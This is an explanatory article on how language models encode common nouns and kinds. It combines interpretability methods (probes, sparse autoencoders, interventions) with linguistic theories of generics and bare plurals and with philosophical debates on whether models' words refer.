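# How language models represent common nouns and kinds

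## Nouns, kinds and the numbers inside a language model

A common noun, such as "tiger", "gold" or "chair", applies to many things, unlike a proper name such as "Paris", which applies to one. Common nouns classify things into kinds, such as the species tiger or the substance gold, as distinct from any one animal or nugget. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce common nouns fluently and encode each one as long lists of numbers. Researchers have searched those numbers for signs that models sort things into kinds. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in a model, or even the words it prints, refers to kinds.

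Part of the difficulty is that the same noun can be used to talk about an individual, about members of a kind in general, or about the kind itself. "A tiger escaped" is about one animal. "Tigers have stripes" is about tigers in general, and is still true if a few tigers have none. "Tigers are endangered" is about the species. A single tiger can be in danger, but "endangered" in this sense, like "extinct", describes a species rather than an individual animal.

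Linguists call "Tigers have stripes" a generic sentence because it generalizes without an explicit quantifier such as "all" or "most" and tolerates exceptions. "Is endangered" is a kind-level predicate, one that is true of a kind but not of its individual members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* offers some tests for telling these uses apart. Replacing "tiger" with the more general noun "animal" keeps "A tiger escaped" true, but turns "Tigers have stripes" into the false "Animals have stripes". Kind-level predicates also sound wrong with "a", as in "A tiger is widespread", unless the phrase means some variety of tiger. A plural subject is not enough to identify a generic sentence, since "Tigers are on the front lawn" has the same subject as "Tigers are striped" but is about particular animals.

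Scholars disagree about which generic sentences are about a kind and which are about its members. Most semanticists treat "Tigers have stripes" as a generalization over individual tigers, but David Liebesman has argued that it simply attributes stripes to the kind. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie, in *Generics*, describes all generics as general claims about kinds.

### From text to hidden states

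A language model operates on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Words aren't always split where a linguist would split them. For example, GPT-4's tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). A common noun like "tiger" may be one token, but a rarer noun may be three or four, in which case a researcher has to decide which token's numbers to use for the noun.

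The model's first step replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, called its input embedding. The embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so "tiger" starts out identically in "a hungry tiger" and "a paper tiger". The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design that nearly all current language models share, each layer makes two additions to the vector at each token. Attention adds a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. A feed-forward network then adds the result of a further calculation on that one vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write the update as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, it comes to this:

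state after a layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, the state at the first layer encodes little more than which token is present. Attention lets "paper" affect the states for "tiger" at later layers.

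After the last layer, the model uses the final state to predict the next token. Every token in the vocabulary has a second fixed vector, called its output or unembedding vector. To score a token, the model multiplies the final state and the token's output vector entry by entry and adds up the products. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. After "Tigers are", the candidates might include "endangered", "striped" and "on". During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, often billions of them, to make the token that came next in human text more probable. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on human ratings of its outputs, but no one writes in an entry for tigers or for animals at any stage.

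A language model represents "tiger" with an input embedding, an output vector, and a different hidden state for each layer and context, so the word has no single vector. Results about output vectors concern how the model distinguishes candidate next words, and they may not hold for hidden states in the middle layers.

Most current models also work strictly from left to right, so a state can depend only on its own token and the ones before it. This has an awkward consequence for the tiger sentences. "Tigers have stripes" and "Tigers are endangered" begin with the same token, so the hidden states at "Tigers" are identical in the two sentences, at every layer. If a model distinguishes talk about members from talk about the kind, the difference has to turn up later, at "have stripes" and "are endangered", or else earlier words have to supply it. (BERT, an older model that appears in many experiments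 on nouns, takes in context from both sides and escapes the problem.)

### Three ways of studying a hidden state

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each of a set of labels, such as "animal" and "artefact". To build one, a researcher collects the states a model produces for many nouns, labels them by hand or from a dictionary, and trains the probe to predict the labels from the states. The most common kind of probe is linear, which means it multiplies the state by a table of weights, adds a constant and applies softmax. The researcher then tests the probe on nouns left out of the training. A good score means that the label can be recovered from the states, though the probe may be using some other property that is correlated with the label.

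A sparse autoencoder converts a hidden state into a much longer list of strengths, nearly all of them zero, and uses them to build an approximate copy of the state. Each strength belongs to one vector in a learned dictionary, and the copy is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its strength. Training reduces both the squared difference between the state and its copy and a penalty on the total of the strengths, which keeps the number of nonzero strengths small. A feature is a dictionary vector together with its strength on a given input. Features come without labels, so a person or another model reads the passages where a feature is strongest and proposes a name, such as "big cats", which may be wrong.

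In an intervention, researchers change a model's internal state at a chosen place while it runs and measure how its predictions change. They can erase the part of the state that lies along a direction a probe has learned, or swap in material from elsewhere. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper on verbalizable representations, gives an example with common nouns. Claude completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found a pattern linked to it partway through the layers. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6.

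### Four claims about a state and a kind

A paper's claim that a model "represents tigers as animals" could mean that a hidden state carries information about the kind; that the model uses this information; that the state represents the kind, and so can be right or wrong about it; or that the state, or the noun the model prints, refers to the kind. The paper's wording often doesn't make clear which is meant. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that people in machine learning often call any internal state a "representation".

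Information is the cheapest of these. Smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature, to take the examples in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), by the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein. For hidden states, Harding makes the idea exact with mutual information, the amount by which learning the state reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the label, h is the state, H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy loss, is never smaller in expectation than H(Z | h), so subtracting it from H(Z) gives a lower bound on the information the states carry about the label. If half the nouns in a test name animals, H(Z) is one bit. If a probe then has an average loss of 0.2 bits, the states carry at least 0.8 bits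 about whether a noun names an animal. The measure applies to the whole collection of states, and a single state in isolation carries no information in this sense.

That finding is real but modest, because the word alone already carries the same information. Anyone who knows English can tell that "tiger" names an animal, and a classifier with enough stored knowledge could do the same from a state that preserved only the token's identity. Whether the model itself uses the category is a separate question, since information can be present without being used, as a tree's rings carry information about its age that the tree doesn't use.

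To show that a model uses the information a state carries about a label, a researcher has to intervene. Harding's criterion is that the model does worse at its task when the researcher reduces that information and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Both steps are hard. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers extract the category, so an edit that defeats the researcher's probe may leave information the model can still use. One vector also carries information about many things, so deleting "animal" from the state for "tiger" may also delete "has legs" or "is dangerous", and the model may do worse because of those losses. A null result is just as hard to interpret, because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a model can perform as well after an erasure if it holds the same information somewhere else.

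Harding ties each claim of representation to a task, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes the claims much less general and less explanatory. Anthropic's swap experiments partly support both views. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" correctly changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that one state serves many purposes. But when the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was working on a Spanish passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author in that language, yet still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It seems that researchers have to measure case by case how generally a model uses a representation. For example, a model that uses "animal" to choose a verb may not use it to decide whether a tiger has a liver.

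Representation adds the possibility of error. Suppose a feature is active for "horse", "pony" and "mare" and also for "seahorse". It might represent horses and be wrong about seahorses, or it might represent a mixed category, horses and things named after them, and never be wrong. A complete record of when the feature is active would fit both descriptions, and a complete record of its effects might too. Philosophers discuss the same problem using frogs. If a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to a bee, the pattern of causes doesn't determine whether the state represents flies and is sometimes wrong, or represents flies-or-bees and is never wrong. Appealing to information doesn't solve the problem, at least in the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict sense, in which a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so.

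The usual answer appeals to function. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain that on such theories a state represents what it is supposed to respond to, as fixed by a history of selection. That history is evolution in animals and would be training in a language model. Once a theory has supplied a standard of correctness, experiments can test for error. Millière and Buckner give the example of a model that uses a plural verb with a singular subject. If a probe finds "plural" in the state, and shifting the state towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is decent evidence that the state was wrong about the subject and caused the mistake. The same procedure would work for "seahorse" only if we already had grounds for saying that the feature's function is to track horses. *Representation in large language models* drops the capacity for error from its list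 of criteria, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. That may be right about diagnosis, but it does not settle the seahorse question, because a claim about what a state represents still has to specify which of the two categories is meant.

Referring to a kind also requires a link to the world beyond language. A state could have the function of tracking which nouns behave like "tiger" in English text, including which verbs they take and which adjectives precede them, and could perform it well or badly without being about any actual animal. Harding says explicitly that the properties in her examples can all count as linguistic and that her account leaves open the link to the world. According to Millière and Buckner, a state about things outside language needs a causal connection to those things, which human-written text may provide indirectly.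 They also require that the state was selected for carrying information about those things. Next-token prediction does not obviously select for that, but later training that rewards factual accuracy might.

The nouns a model prints complicate the order of the four claims. Many philosophers accept externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends on its history and surroundings, and not only on what its user knows or has in mind. If they are right, the word "tiger" in a model's output might refer to tigers because the people who wrote the training text referred to them, whatever the hidden states contain. But for a hidden state to refer to tigers, the other three claims do seem to need to hold, since it would be strange to say that a state referred to tigers if it carried no information about them and played no part in the model's computation.

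Another question is what a state would refer to. A state with the right connection to tigers is connected to individual tigers, which people meet, photograph and write about, and through them to the species. Researchers who test only sentences like "A tiger escaped" cannot distinguish a state that stands for the species from one that applies to each animal, because both would be active in the same places. To distinguish them, researchers need predicates that are true of one but not the other, such as "is endangered".

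## What a common noun stands for

The simplest account of what "tiger" means works well with quantifiers but fails with words like "endangered". On this account the noun is a predicate, true of each tiger and false of everything else, so it picks out a set. *Reference to Kinds Across Languages* (Chierchia, 1998) gives this as the usual view, usually held together with the claim that a noun needs a word like "the" or "every" in front of it before it can be the subject of a verb. "Every tiger has stripes" is true if the set of tigers lies inside the set of striped things, and "A tiger escaped" is true if the set of tigers and the set of escapees share a member. But no single tiger is endangered in the sense that the species is. "Dodo" and "unicorn" also now pick out the same set, the empty one, although only dodos are extinct. Semanticists fix part of this by letting the set vary from one possible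 situation to another, so that the two nouns pick out different sets in situations where there are dodos.

If nouns are predicates, a speaker who understands "tiger" should have some way of sorting tigers from other things, and a researcher would look inside the speaker for a test of membership. The account doesn't specify how the test works, so a rule based on stripes and a rule based on ancestry are equally good if they pick out the same animals. It also gives no reason to expect a separate representation of the species.

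### Carlson's names for kinds

In *A Unified Analysis of the English Bare Plural* (1977), the linguist Greg Carlson argued that a bare plural (a plural noun with no determiner, like "dogs" in "Dogs bark") is always the proper name of a kind. He thought of kinds as individuals that, unlike ordinary individuals, can be in many places at once.

The most direct evidence that a common noun can stand for a kind comes from kind-level predicates, such as "extinct" and "widespread". "Goats are extinct" and "Lions are extinct" are false, but they make sense, as does "This kind of animal is extinct". "Fred is extinct" and "All goats are extinct" do not make sense, and "A lion is extinct" is as odd as "A tiger is widespread". *Revisiting kind predication* (Guerrini, 2024) calls this contrast the main argument for thinking that bare plurals can denote kinds.

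There are few such predicates, and they don't show that "dogs" names a kind in "Dogs are sitting on my lawn", which seems to be about some particular dogs. Carlson argues that it does by comparing bare plurals with phrases that explicitly mention a kind. "A dog was everywhere" has only a bizarre reading, in which one dog was in every place, but "Dogs were everywhere" and "This kind of animal was everywhere" are both normal. "Minnie wishes to talk with a young psychiatrist" may be about a particular psychiatrist, but the sentence loses that reading if we replace "a young psychiatrist" with "young psychiatrists" or "this kind of psychiatrist". Neither pattern would make sense if "dogs" were just the plural of "a dog". Pronouns are further evidence for Carlson's view. In "Elephants are not widespread, although they are strong", the first claim is about the kind and the second is about its members,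 yet "they" refers back to "elephants".

To explain why "Dogs are running" seems to be about particular dogs, Carlson puts the difference in the predicate. Being intelligent is a property of the individual, but running at this moment is a property of a "stage", a stretch of the individual's existence. A stage of a kind is simply one or more of its members at a time and place. With d for the kind and R for the relation between a stage and what it is a stage of, the two sorts of sentence come out as:

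Dogs are intelligent: intelligent(d)

Dogs are running: there is an x such that R(x, d) and x is running

Linguists disagree about whether a bare plural always has the same kind of meaning. Krifka (2004) reviews the view that bare plurals are ambiguous, so that "potatoes" sometimes names a kind and sometimes serves as the plural of "a potato", as in "Potatoes rolled out of the bag".

If Carlson is right, a speaker should have a single item for dogs that stays the same in "Dogs are widespread", "Dogs bark" and "Dogs are running", and the differences should come from the predicate. A language model that reads from left to right will always meet this expectation when the noun comes first, because it processes the noun before it sees the predicate, so meeting it isn't evidence for his view. Carlson deliberately leaves out how a speaker judges a generic sentence. He treats whether "Birds have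 wings" would still be true if 200 out of 600 birds hatched without them as a question about how we find out facts, not semantics.

In a later draft, *Generics and Concepts* (2006), Carlson finds it plausible that kinds correspond to something in the mind, which psychologists call concepts, but he does not equate the two. Even if everyone believed that snakes were slimy, "Snakes are slimy" would still be false, because snakes aren't slimy.

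### From a property to a kind and back

Chierchia defends an updated version of Carlson's theory that omits stages. He keeps both the set and the kind, and adds two operations that convert between them.

Suppose that Fido, Barky and Spotty are all the dogs there are. The singular noun "dog" is true of each of them, and the plural "dogs" is true of four groups, the three pairs and the trio. Chierchia's "down" operation makes a kind out of this plural property by taking, in each possible situation, the largest group that the property is true of. Here that group is the trio. In a situation where the only dogs are Barky and another dog, Rex, it is those two. The theory models the dog-kind as the whole function from situations to groups, so the kind can stay the same while its members change.

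The operation "up" goes the other way. Applied to the dog-kind, it yields a property true of any part of the group that the kind picks out. Fido alone has this property, and so does the pair Fido and Barky, so the property is now true of seven things where the plural "dogs" was true of four. With these two operations Chierchia can keep "dogs" as the name of a kind and still get at individual dogs when a predicate calls for them:

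Dogs are widespread: widespread(down(dogs))

Dogs are ruining my garden: there is an x such that up(down(dogs)) is true of x, and x is ruining my garden

Chierchia's theory also explains why English has "Dogs are rare" but not "Dog is rare". Applied to the singular property, "down" can pick out at most one dog in any situation. Chierchia requires that a kind be able to have more than one instance, so "down" is undefined for "dog" and the bare singular names nothing. He argues that languages differ in what their nouns stand for. In Chinese, nouns name kinds directly and can stand alone as subjects, but speakers need an extra word to count with them, like "piece" in "two pieces of furniture". In French, nouns are predicates and can rarely stand alone.

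Chierchia has a broad notion of kinds, in which what counts as a kind depends on a community's shared knowledge rather than on grammar. Chairs, cars and even intelligent students qualify if people can attribute sufficiently regular behaviour to them, but the broken old shoes that one person left behind probably don't.

Chierchia's theory gives little help to anyone looking inside speakers to see whether they store the property or the kind, because by his account these are two ways of packaging the same information. A state that carried either would carry the other, so the measures of information described earlier could not separate them. Only the speaker's later use of the state, with "widespread" or with "ruining my garden", could distinguish the two. Chierchia also declines to say what kinds really are. His functions are a device for computing truth conditions and imply nothing about what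 a brain or a network contains.

### Gen, and doing without it

"Dogs bark" needs something more, since it is neither about the kind as a whole in the way "widespread" is nor true merely because some dog is barking. Most semanticists posit an unpronounced quantifier, Gen. They model it on adverbs like "usually", following David Lewis's work from 1975, and Manfred Krifka and colleagues gave the analysis its standard form twenty years later. Leslie (2015), in *Generics Oversimplified*, writes out "Tigers are striped" like this:

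Gen x [x is a tiger] [x is striped]

The form has three parts: the quantifier Gen, a restrictor that says which things are under discussion, and a scope that says what is true of them. Replacing Gen with "usually" gives the form of "Tigers are usually striped". One argument for this structure is that it explains ambiguities. Kirkpatrick's *Are generics quantificational?* (2024) discusses Carlson's example "Typhoons arise in this part of the Pacific". The sentence can mean that typhoons generally come from there, with typhoons in the restrictor, or that the region generally produces typhoons, with the region in the restrictor. The second reading can be true even if most typhoons come from somewhere else.

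Semanticists don't agree on what Gen means. They have tried to define it using conditional probabilities, ways of being normal and several kinds of possible world. The difficulty is that the truth of a generic sentence doesn't simply depend on how many members of the kind fit it. "Ducks lay eggs" is true and "Ducks are female" is false, although more ducks are female than lay eggs. "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true even though only about one percent of mosquitoes carry it, and "Books are paperbacks" is false though over eighty percent of books are. The Gen analysis suggests that speakers keep track of which part of a sentence restricts the generalization and which part states it, but it can't be used to predict how they weigh exceptions until someone settles what Gen means.

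David Liebesman proposed in 2011 to get rid of Gen. On his view, "Tigers are striped" has the same form as "Dinosaurs are extinct". Each just applies a property to a kind, as in striped(tigers). Kinds get such properties from their members in unsystematic ways, much as a table is wooden because most of its parts are but touches the wall because a few of its parts do. He points out that no known language pronounces Gen and that nobody has managed to say what it means. He also uses the example "Mosquitoes are widespread and irritating". "Widespread" requires a kind, so the sentence's single subject presumably names one, and "irritating" must then apply to the kind as well.

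Leslie thinks the mosquito example can be answered, but she has counterexamples of her own. "Tigers are not kinds" sounds true, but if "tigers" simply named the kind, the sentence would be as false as "*Panthera tigris* is not a kind". Similarly, if "cats" were just a name, "Cats lick themselves" would mean "Cats lick cats", which could be true even if every cat licked its neighbours and never itself. Carlson had noticed this problem in the 1970s and added an operator to the predicate to deal with it, but he later replaced that operator with Gen.

 

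Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Generic Excluded Middle*, builds an argument on negation. Generic Excluded Middle is the principle that joining any plural generic to its opposite with "or" gives a true sentence. Take "Books are paperbacks or books are not paperbacks". If "books" names a single thing, then "Books are not paperbacks" simply denies "Books are paperbacks", just as "John is not happy" denies "John is happy". By ordinary logic one of the two must be true. But neither is, so "books" isn't working as a name. With Gen there is room for both to fail, because the negation can go in two places:

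It is not the case that books are paperbacks: not Gen x [x is a book] [x is a paperback]

Books are not paperbacks: Gen x [x is a book] [x is not a paperback]

Gen doesn't guarantee the right result, as Kirkpatrick admits, since on some definitions of it the two forms are equivalent after all.

A defender of kinds can answer that a kind may inherit neither a property nor its opposite from its members. Kirkpatrick replies that this has strange consequences. The kind *fair coin* would neither land heads nor not land heads, yet it would have the property of either landing heads or not, because every fair coin does one or the other.

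Guerrini's work suggests a better answer. Suppose half the books on a table are paperbacks. Neither "The books are paperbacks" nor "The books are not paperbacks" is true, but nobody concludes that "the books" fails to refer. Linguists call this homogeneity, and it is common with plurals. Guerrini argues that some generics work the same way, with an operator that distributes the predicate over the members of the kind. If so, a bare plural can name a kind and still violate Generic Excluded Middle. Liebesman can't simply adopt this answer, because the operator is the sort of extra structure he wanted to avoid. The philosopher Matt Teichman, whose theory Kirkpatrick also discusses, already accepts some extra structure, an unpronounced modifier that turns a predicate of individuals into a predicate of kinds. The argument therefore counts against the simplest form of kind predication but doesn't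 rule out reference to kinds.

Leslie's own theory involves the strongest psychological claims in this debate. She defends the three-part form against Liebesman, but denies that generics are about how many members of a kind have a property. According to Kirkpatrick's account of the theory, generics express default generalizations, the mind's most basic way of forming general judgements. On this account, generics belong to fast, automatic thinking, whereas "all" and "most" belong to slower, more effortful thinking. The evidence is that children acquire generics early, adults tend to accept "all" statements when only the generic is true, and people readily accept generics about striking dangers, such as "Pit bulls attack people".

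Quantifiers such as "most" are sensitive only to the pattern of which things fall into which sets, so exchanging the individuals one for one while preserving the pattern does not change the truth value. Defenders of the default theory also argue that generics lack this feature. If one percent of mosquitoes had a torn wing, for instance, "Mosquitoes have torn wings" would not be true, although "Mosquitoes carry malaria" is true with the same numbers. Kirkpatrick answers that several well-known definitions of Gen do have the feature once they take into account possible situations as well as actual individuals.

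The default theory predicts that speakers store properties with a kind directly, without tallying cases, and judge generics differently from statements with "most". Carlson's 2006 draft describes experiments that suggest a further division among the stored properties. The psychologists Sandeep Prasada and Elaine Dillingham found that people see a principled connection between some kinds and their properties. For example, people think that a dog has four legs because it is a dog, and that it ought to have four legs. They see barns and redness as merely going together. Carlson notes that English grammar seems to reflect the same division, since "A car has four wheels" is a natural generalization and "A barn is red" is not. Neither the default theory nor these findings determine which animals the word "dog" refers to.

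### Twin Earth, tigers and chairs

Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke argued in the 1970s that nothing inside a speaker could determine on its own what a common noun such as "water" stands for. In Putnam's best-known thought experiment, Twin Earth is a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps looks and tastes like water but is a different compound, XYZ. In 1750, nobody on either planet knows what the liquid is made of. A man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have the same beliefs about what they call "water" and, setting aside the liquid in their bodies, the same internal states. Putnam concluded that the man on Earth nevertheless refers to H2O and his double to XYZ, because each uses the word for whatever is the same substance as the samples around him.

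Kripke reached a similar conclusion from proper names. A name can refer to someone through a chain of speakers that leads back to the person, even if the latest speaker knows almost nothing about them. He thought "gold" and "tiger" work in much the same way. We may pick out tigers by their stripes, but even if we discovered that we had been wrong about nearly everything we associated with them, the word would still have referred to tigers.

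In *The Semantics of Common Nouns and the Nature of Semantics*, Almog and Bianchi argue that "tiger" refers to a kind, as "Aristotle" refers to a man. The set of tigers differs from one possible situation to another, which seems to conflict with the claim that "tiger" picks out the same thing in all of them. They call this problem bogus because "tiger" never referred to a set. On their view, descriptions have sets of things that satisfy them, while nouns either refer or, like "unicorn", fail to refer.

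It is less clear whether any of this extends to "chair". Putnam thought it extended to artefacts, and imagined us discovering that pencils are organisms. The opposing argument, which Almog and Bianchi trace to Stephen Schwartz, is that being a tiger depends on DNA and descent, which no designer controls, while being a pencil depends on function and perhaps on what the maker intended. "Pencil" would then mean something like a description of that function. Almog and Bianchi reply that this confuses the metaphysical question of what makes something a pencil with the question of what the word means. On their view, "pencil" can refer to the kind regardless of what makes something a pencil.

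"Chair" may refer to a kind, but the Twin Earth argument does not work for chairs. If people on Twin Earth sat on objects just like our chairs but made of some unknown material, those objects would still be chairs, and the word would apply to the same things on both planets. Students have no hidden structure to discover either, but a speaker can still be wrong about who is a student, because the rules of schools and universities decide it. Two communities might have different rules, and a person in one might have the same inner states as a double in the other if neither had looked into those rules. Tyler Burge made this kind of argument in 1979 with "arthritis", which a patient may wrongly believe can occur in the thigh. So the reference of "student", like that of "water", can depend on things outside the speaker, but for "student" these are other people's practices rather than chemistry.

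Externalism requires very little of an inner representation, which is part of its appeal to those who think a language model's words can refer. Putnam did require a competent speaker to know a stereotype, for example that tigers are striped. But he said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and held that his words "elm" and "beech" still referred to different trees.

### Kinds as vectors

Louise McNally (2017), in *Kinds, descriptions of kinds, concepts, and distributions*, comes closest to connecting these theories with the numbers inside a language model. She criticizes semanticists who use kinds in their formulas for saying very little about what a kind is, and proposes that a common noun denotes a distributional vector, a list of how often the noun occurs near other words. In her invented example, "dog" occurs 53 times with "fur", 22 with "bark" and never with "pen", while "ink" occurs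 33 times with "pen" and never with "fur". A standard measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which for counts like these ranges from 0 (no shared neighboring words) to 1 (counts in the same proportions). Her numbers give about 0.78 for "dog" and "cat" and 0.07 for "dog" and "ink". Unlike a language model's hidden state, such a vector is the same wherever the word occurs.

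To get from the vector to actual dogs, McNally borrows Carlson's relation between a kind and its instances. Here → marks a vector:

x is an adviser: R(x, →adviser)

x is a legal adviser: R(x, →legal + →adviser)

Adding the vectors for "legal" and "adviser" makes a new vector for the narrower kind. In "a clever legal adviser", "clever" describes the person rather than defining a variety of adviser, so McNally applies it only after R has brought in individuals. That explains why "a legal clever adviser" sounds wrong. If the noun simply named a kind, combining it with "legal" would produce a complete statement, that the adviser-kind is legal, but the grammar needs something that can still combine with "a" or "the".

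Only this proposal specifies a format for the inner representation, at least if the vectors stand in for concepts, as McNally suggests. Related nouns should have similar vectors, and the vector for a phrase should be computable from those of its words. McNally acknowledges that such vectors handle words like "every" and "not" badly and that it is unclear how they would support most logical inferences. She calls them still highly inadequate as models of concepts.

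They also don't settle what "the snake" refers to in "The snake is a reptile". McNally offers two formulas. In one, the phrase refers to the snake concept itself. In the other, which is closer to Chierchia, it refers to all the snakes in each situation. The first fits her theory of nouns better, but it makes "extinct" hard to explain, since a species can die out while the concept survives. Both formulas also have trouble with Twin Earth, where the stuff called "water" is XYZ instead of H2O. People there would write the same sentences about "water" as we do, at least until they learned some chemistry, so the word would have the same counts and the same vector. The relation R would have to distinguish H2O from XYZ by itself, and McNally specifies only that R holds when people take a thing to be an instance of the concept.

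## The view that models' nouns inherit reference from human use

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, argue that a language model's word "water" could refer to water even if the model has learned only from text, because the model got the word from people who drank water, called it "water" and wrote about it. They appeal to the text's history because its form can't settle what the word refers to. If people on Earth and Twin Earth write the same sentences, nothing computed from text alone can distinguish H2O from XYZ.

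### A sentence in the sand

Suppose some ants happen to walk through the sand in a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends you a text message with the same sentence. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved this, not Giuseppe Peano. But he has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants' pattern isn't about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like the ants' pattern or Luke's message.

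One might think that Luke refers to Peano because he knows about him, so they suppose that he knows almost nothing. He has read one article on Peano, a single sentence long, and it made the same false claim. His only substantial belief about Peano is really true of Gödel, and he couldn't tell the two men apart. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano.
2. Luke has no knowledge, experience or skill that picks out Peano.
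3. So something else makes the word refer, and the best candidate is its history, a chain of uses that leads back to Peano.
4. A model trained on the same article gets the word from the same chain.
5. So the model's "Peano" refers to Peano too, provided that the model is connected to the chain in the right way.

The argument applies equally to common nouns. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he would still have said something false if he had called an elm a beech. If his ignorance didn't stop his words from referring, it is hard to see why a model's lack of taste and touch should. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and has contact with other people only through a text screen. If Izzy learned to hold ordinary conversations on the screen, most of us would accept that his words referred to things outside the chamber.

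Izzy has a human mind, though, so he can't help with the proviso in step 5, which is the weakest part of the argument. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models satisfy it. Their main evidence is that models converse in fairly normal ways, as members of a speech community do. They also consider the objection that a word refers only if its user intends it to. Reference can't depend on an intention to pick out whoever fits one's beliefs, since Luke's belief fits Gödel. It might depend on something lighter, an implicit intention to go along with the community's use, which we readily credit to small children. They leave open whether models have even that. (Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the argument from an internalist position.)

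### Training in place of an intention

Kripke thought that speakers inherit a name's reference only if they intend to use the name for the same thing as the people they learned it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you got the name from people who used it for the emperor, but you aren't referring to the emperor. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a history of use doesn't transmit reference without an intention to defer to earlier users, and that models can't have this intention.

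In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the philosopher Steffen Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states, and still concludes that the names they produce refer. He distinguishes fixing a name's reference, which usually happens once, from passing it on to later speakers. Models can't fix a reference by pointing at things, but they rarely need to, because nearly all their words come from human speakers.

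According to Koch, borrowing requires something that keeps the borrower's later use continuous with earlier use. When people pick up a name, they intend to use it as others do. After that they use it more or less automatically, and it goes on referring to the same person unless they form a contrary intention. In a model, training takes the place of the initial intention. Pretraining adjusts the weights until the model uses words as they occur in human text, so there is no stage at which it could decide to name an aardvark "Napoleon". Koch thinks Kripke could accept this, because the point of requiring an intention was to exclude such cases. He also concedes that today's models follow human usage only contingently, since someone could train a system to depart from it.

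Koch then extends the argument to common nouns. Kripke held that "gold" refers to the substance that nearly all of a set of sample items are made of, and that the word then passes from speaker to speaker as a name does. Koch borrows a broader category, paradigm terms, from the philosopher Christian Nimtz. A paradigm term applies to whatever stands in a certain relation to actual samples. "Water", for example, applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples. Natural kind terms such as "tiger", "jade" and "electron" are paradigm terms, and Koch argues that "money", "woman" and "point guard" are too. He cites Sally Haslanger's view that samples can fix a word's reference whenever they belong to a reasonably objective type, whether natural or social.

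"Chair" may be a paradigm term, which people use for things of the same type as certain actual chairs, or it may be short for a description such as "seat for one person, with a back". If it is short for a description, Koch's argument doesn't cover it directly, and what it applies to depends on whether "seat", "person" and "back" refer. Inheritance also doesn't determine whether "tigers" names a species, as Carlson held, or is merely true of groups of tigers. If a model inherits the word from human use, its word works in whichever of these ways the human word does.

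Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, disputes Koch's claim that developers build models to apply words "in just the same way" as the training text does. Models learn from statistics about where words occur, which doesn't seem to be how children learn. The text may also record someone apologizing, or looking at a beach ball and calling it red, and Koch doesn't credit models with the abilities these acts require. Green's objection seems to ask too much of Koch, who needs only continuity of reference. An eyewitness to an event and someone who read about it in the newspaper use words differently, yet they refer to the same things.

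It is not obvious that training alone preserves reference. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing patterns of words, and those patterns would be the same on Twin Earth, where "water" refers to a different substance. The patterns preserve reference only if the origin of the text also helps determine what the words refer to. Koch's mechanism can therefore explain only how a model stays connected to the history of human use, and can't replace that history.

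Green has a better objection, which is that Koch overlooks implicit intentions. Koch considers only two possible requirements for later uses of a name, that the speaker explicitly intends to use it as others do or that she merely has no contrary intention. If someone talked about "Obama" all afternoon and then told us she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would start to doubt that she had referred to him. Yet she had no contrary intention, so she meets Koch's condition, provided that she borrowed the name properly.

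Green nevertheless agrees that models' words refer, and gives what he considers an easier argument. An English speaker who knows only that "mbwa" is a noun and "anabweka" a verb can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka". The speaker doesn't know that the sentence means that the dog barks, but "mbwa" still refers to dogs. J. L. Austin called this a phatic act, and for such an act Green requires only that the speaker produce the words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Language models meet this condition, while dust that settles into the same shapes doesn't. The argument also covers words like "every" and "not", which nobody introduced by pointing at samples. But it doesn't explain why sensitivity to grammar should make a string count as the Swahili word for dogs. The natural answer is that the speaker got the word from people who speak Swahili, so the explanation again depends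 on history.

### Photocopies and new sentences

A word can refer even when whatever produced it intended nothing. If the wind blows a page of a biography into a malfunctioning photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this derivative reference because it depends on an earlier use by someone with beliefs and intentions. They use it to defend bibliotechnism, the view that models, like libraries and printing presses, pass on what people have written without having beliefs or desires of their own.

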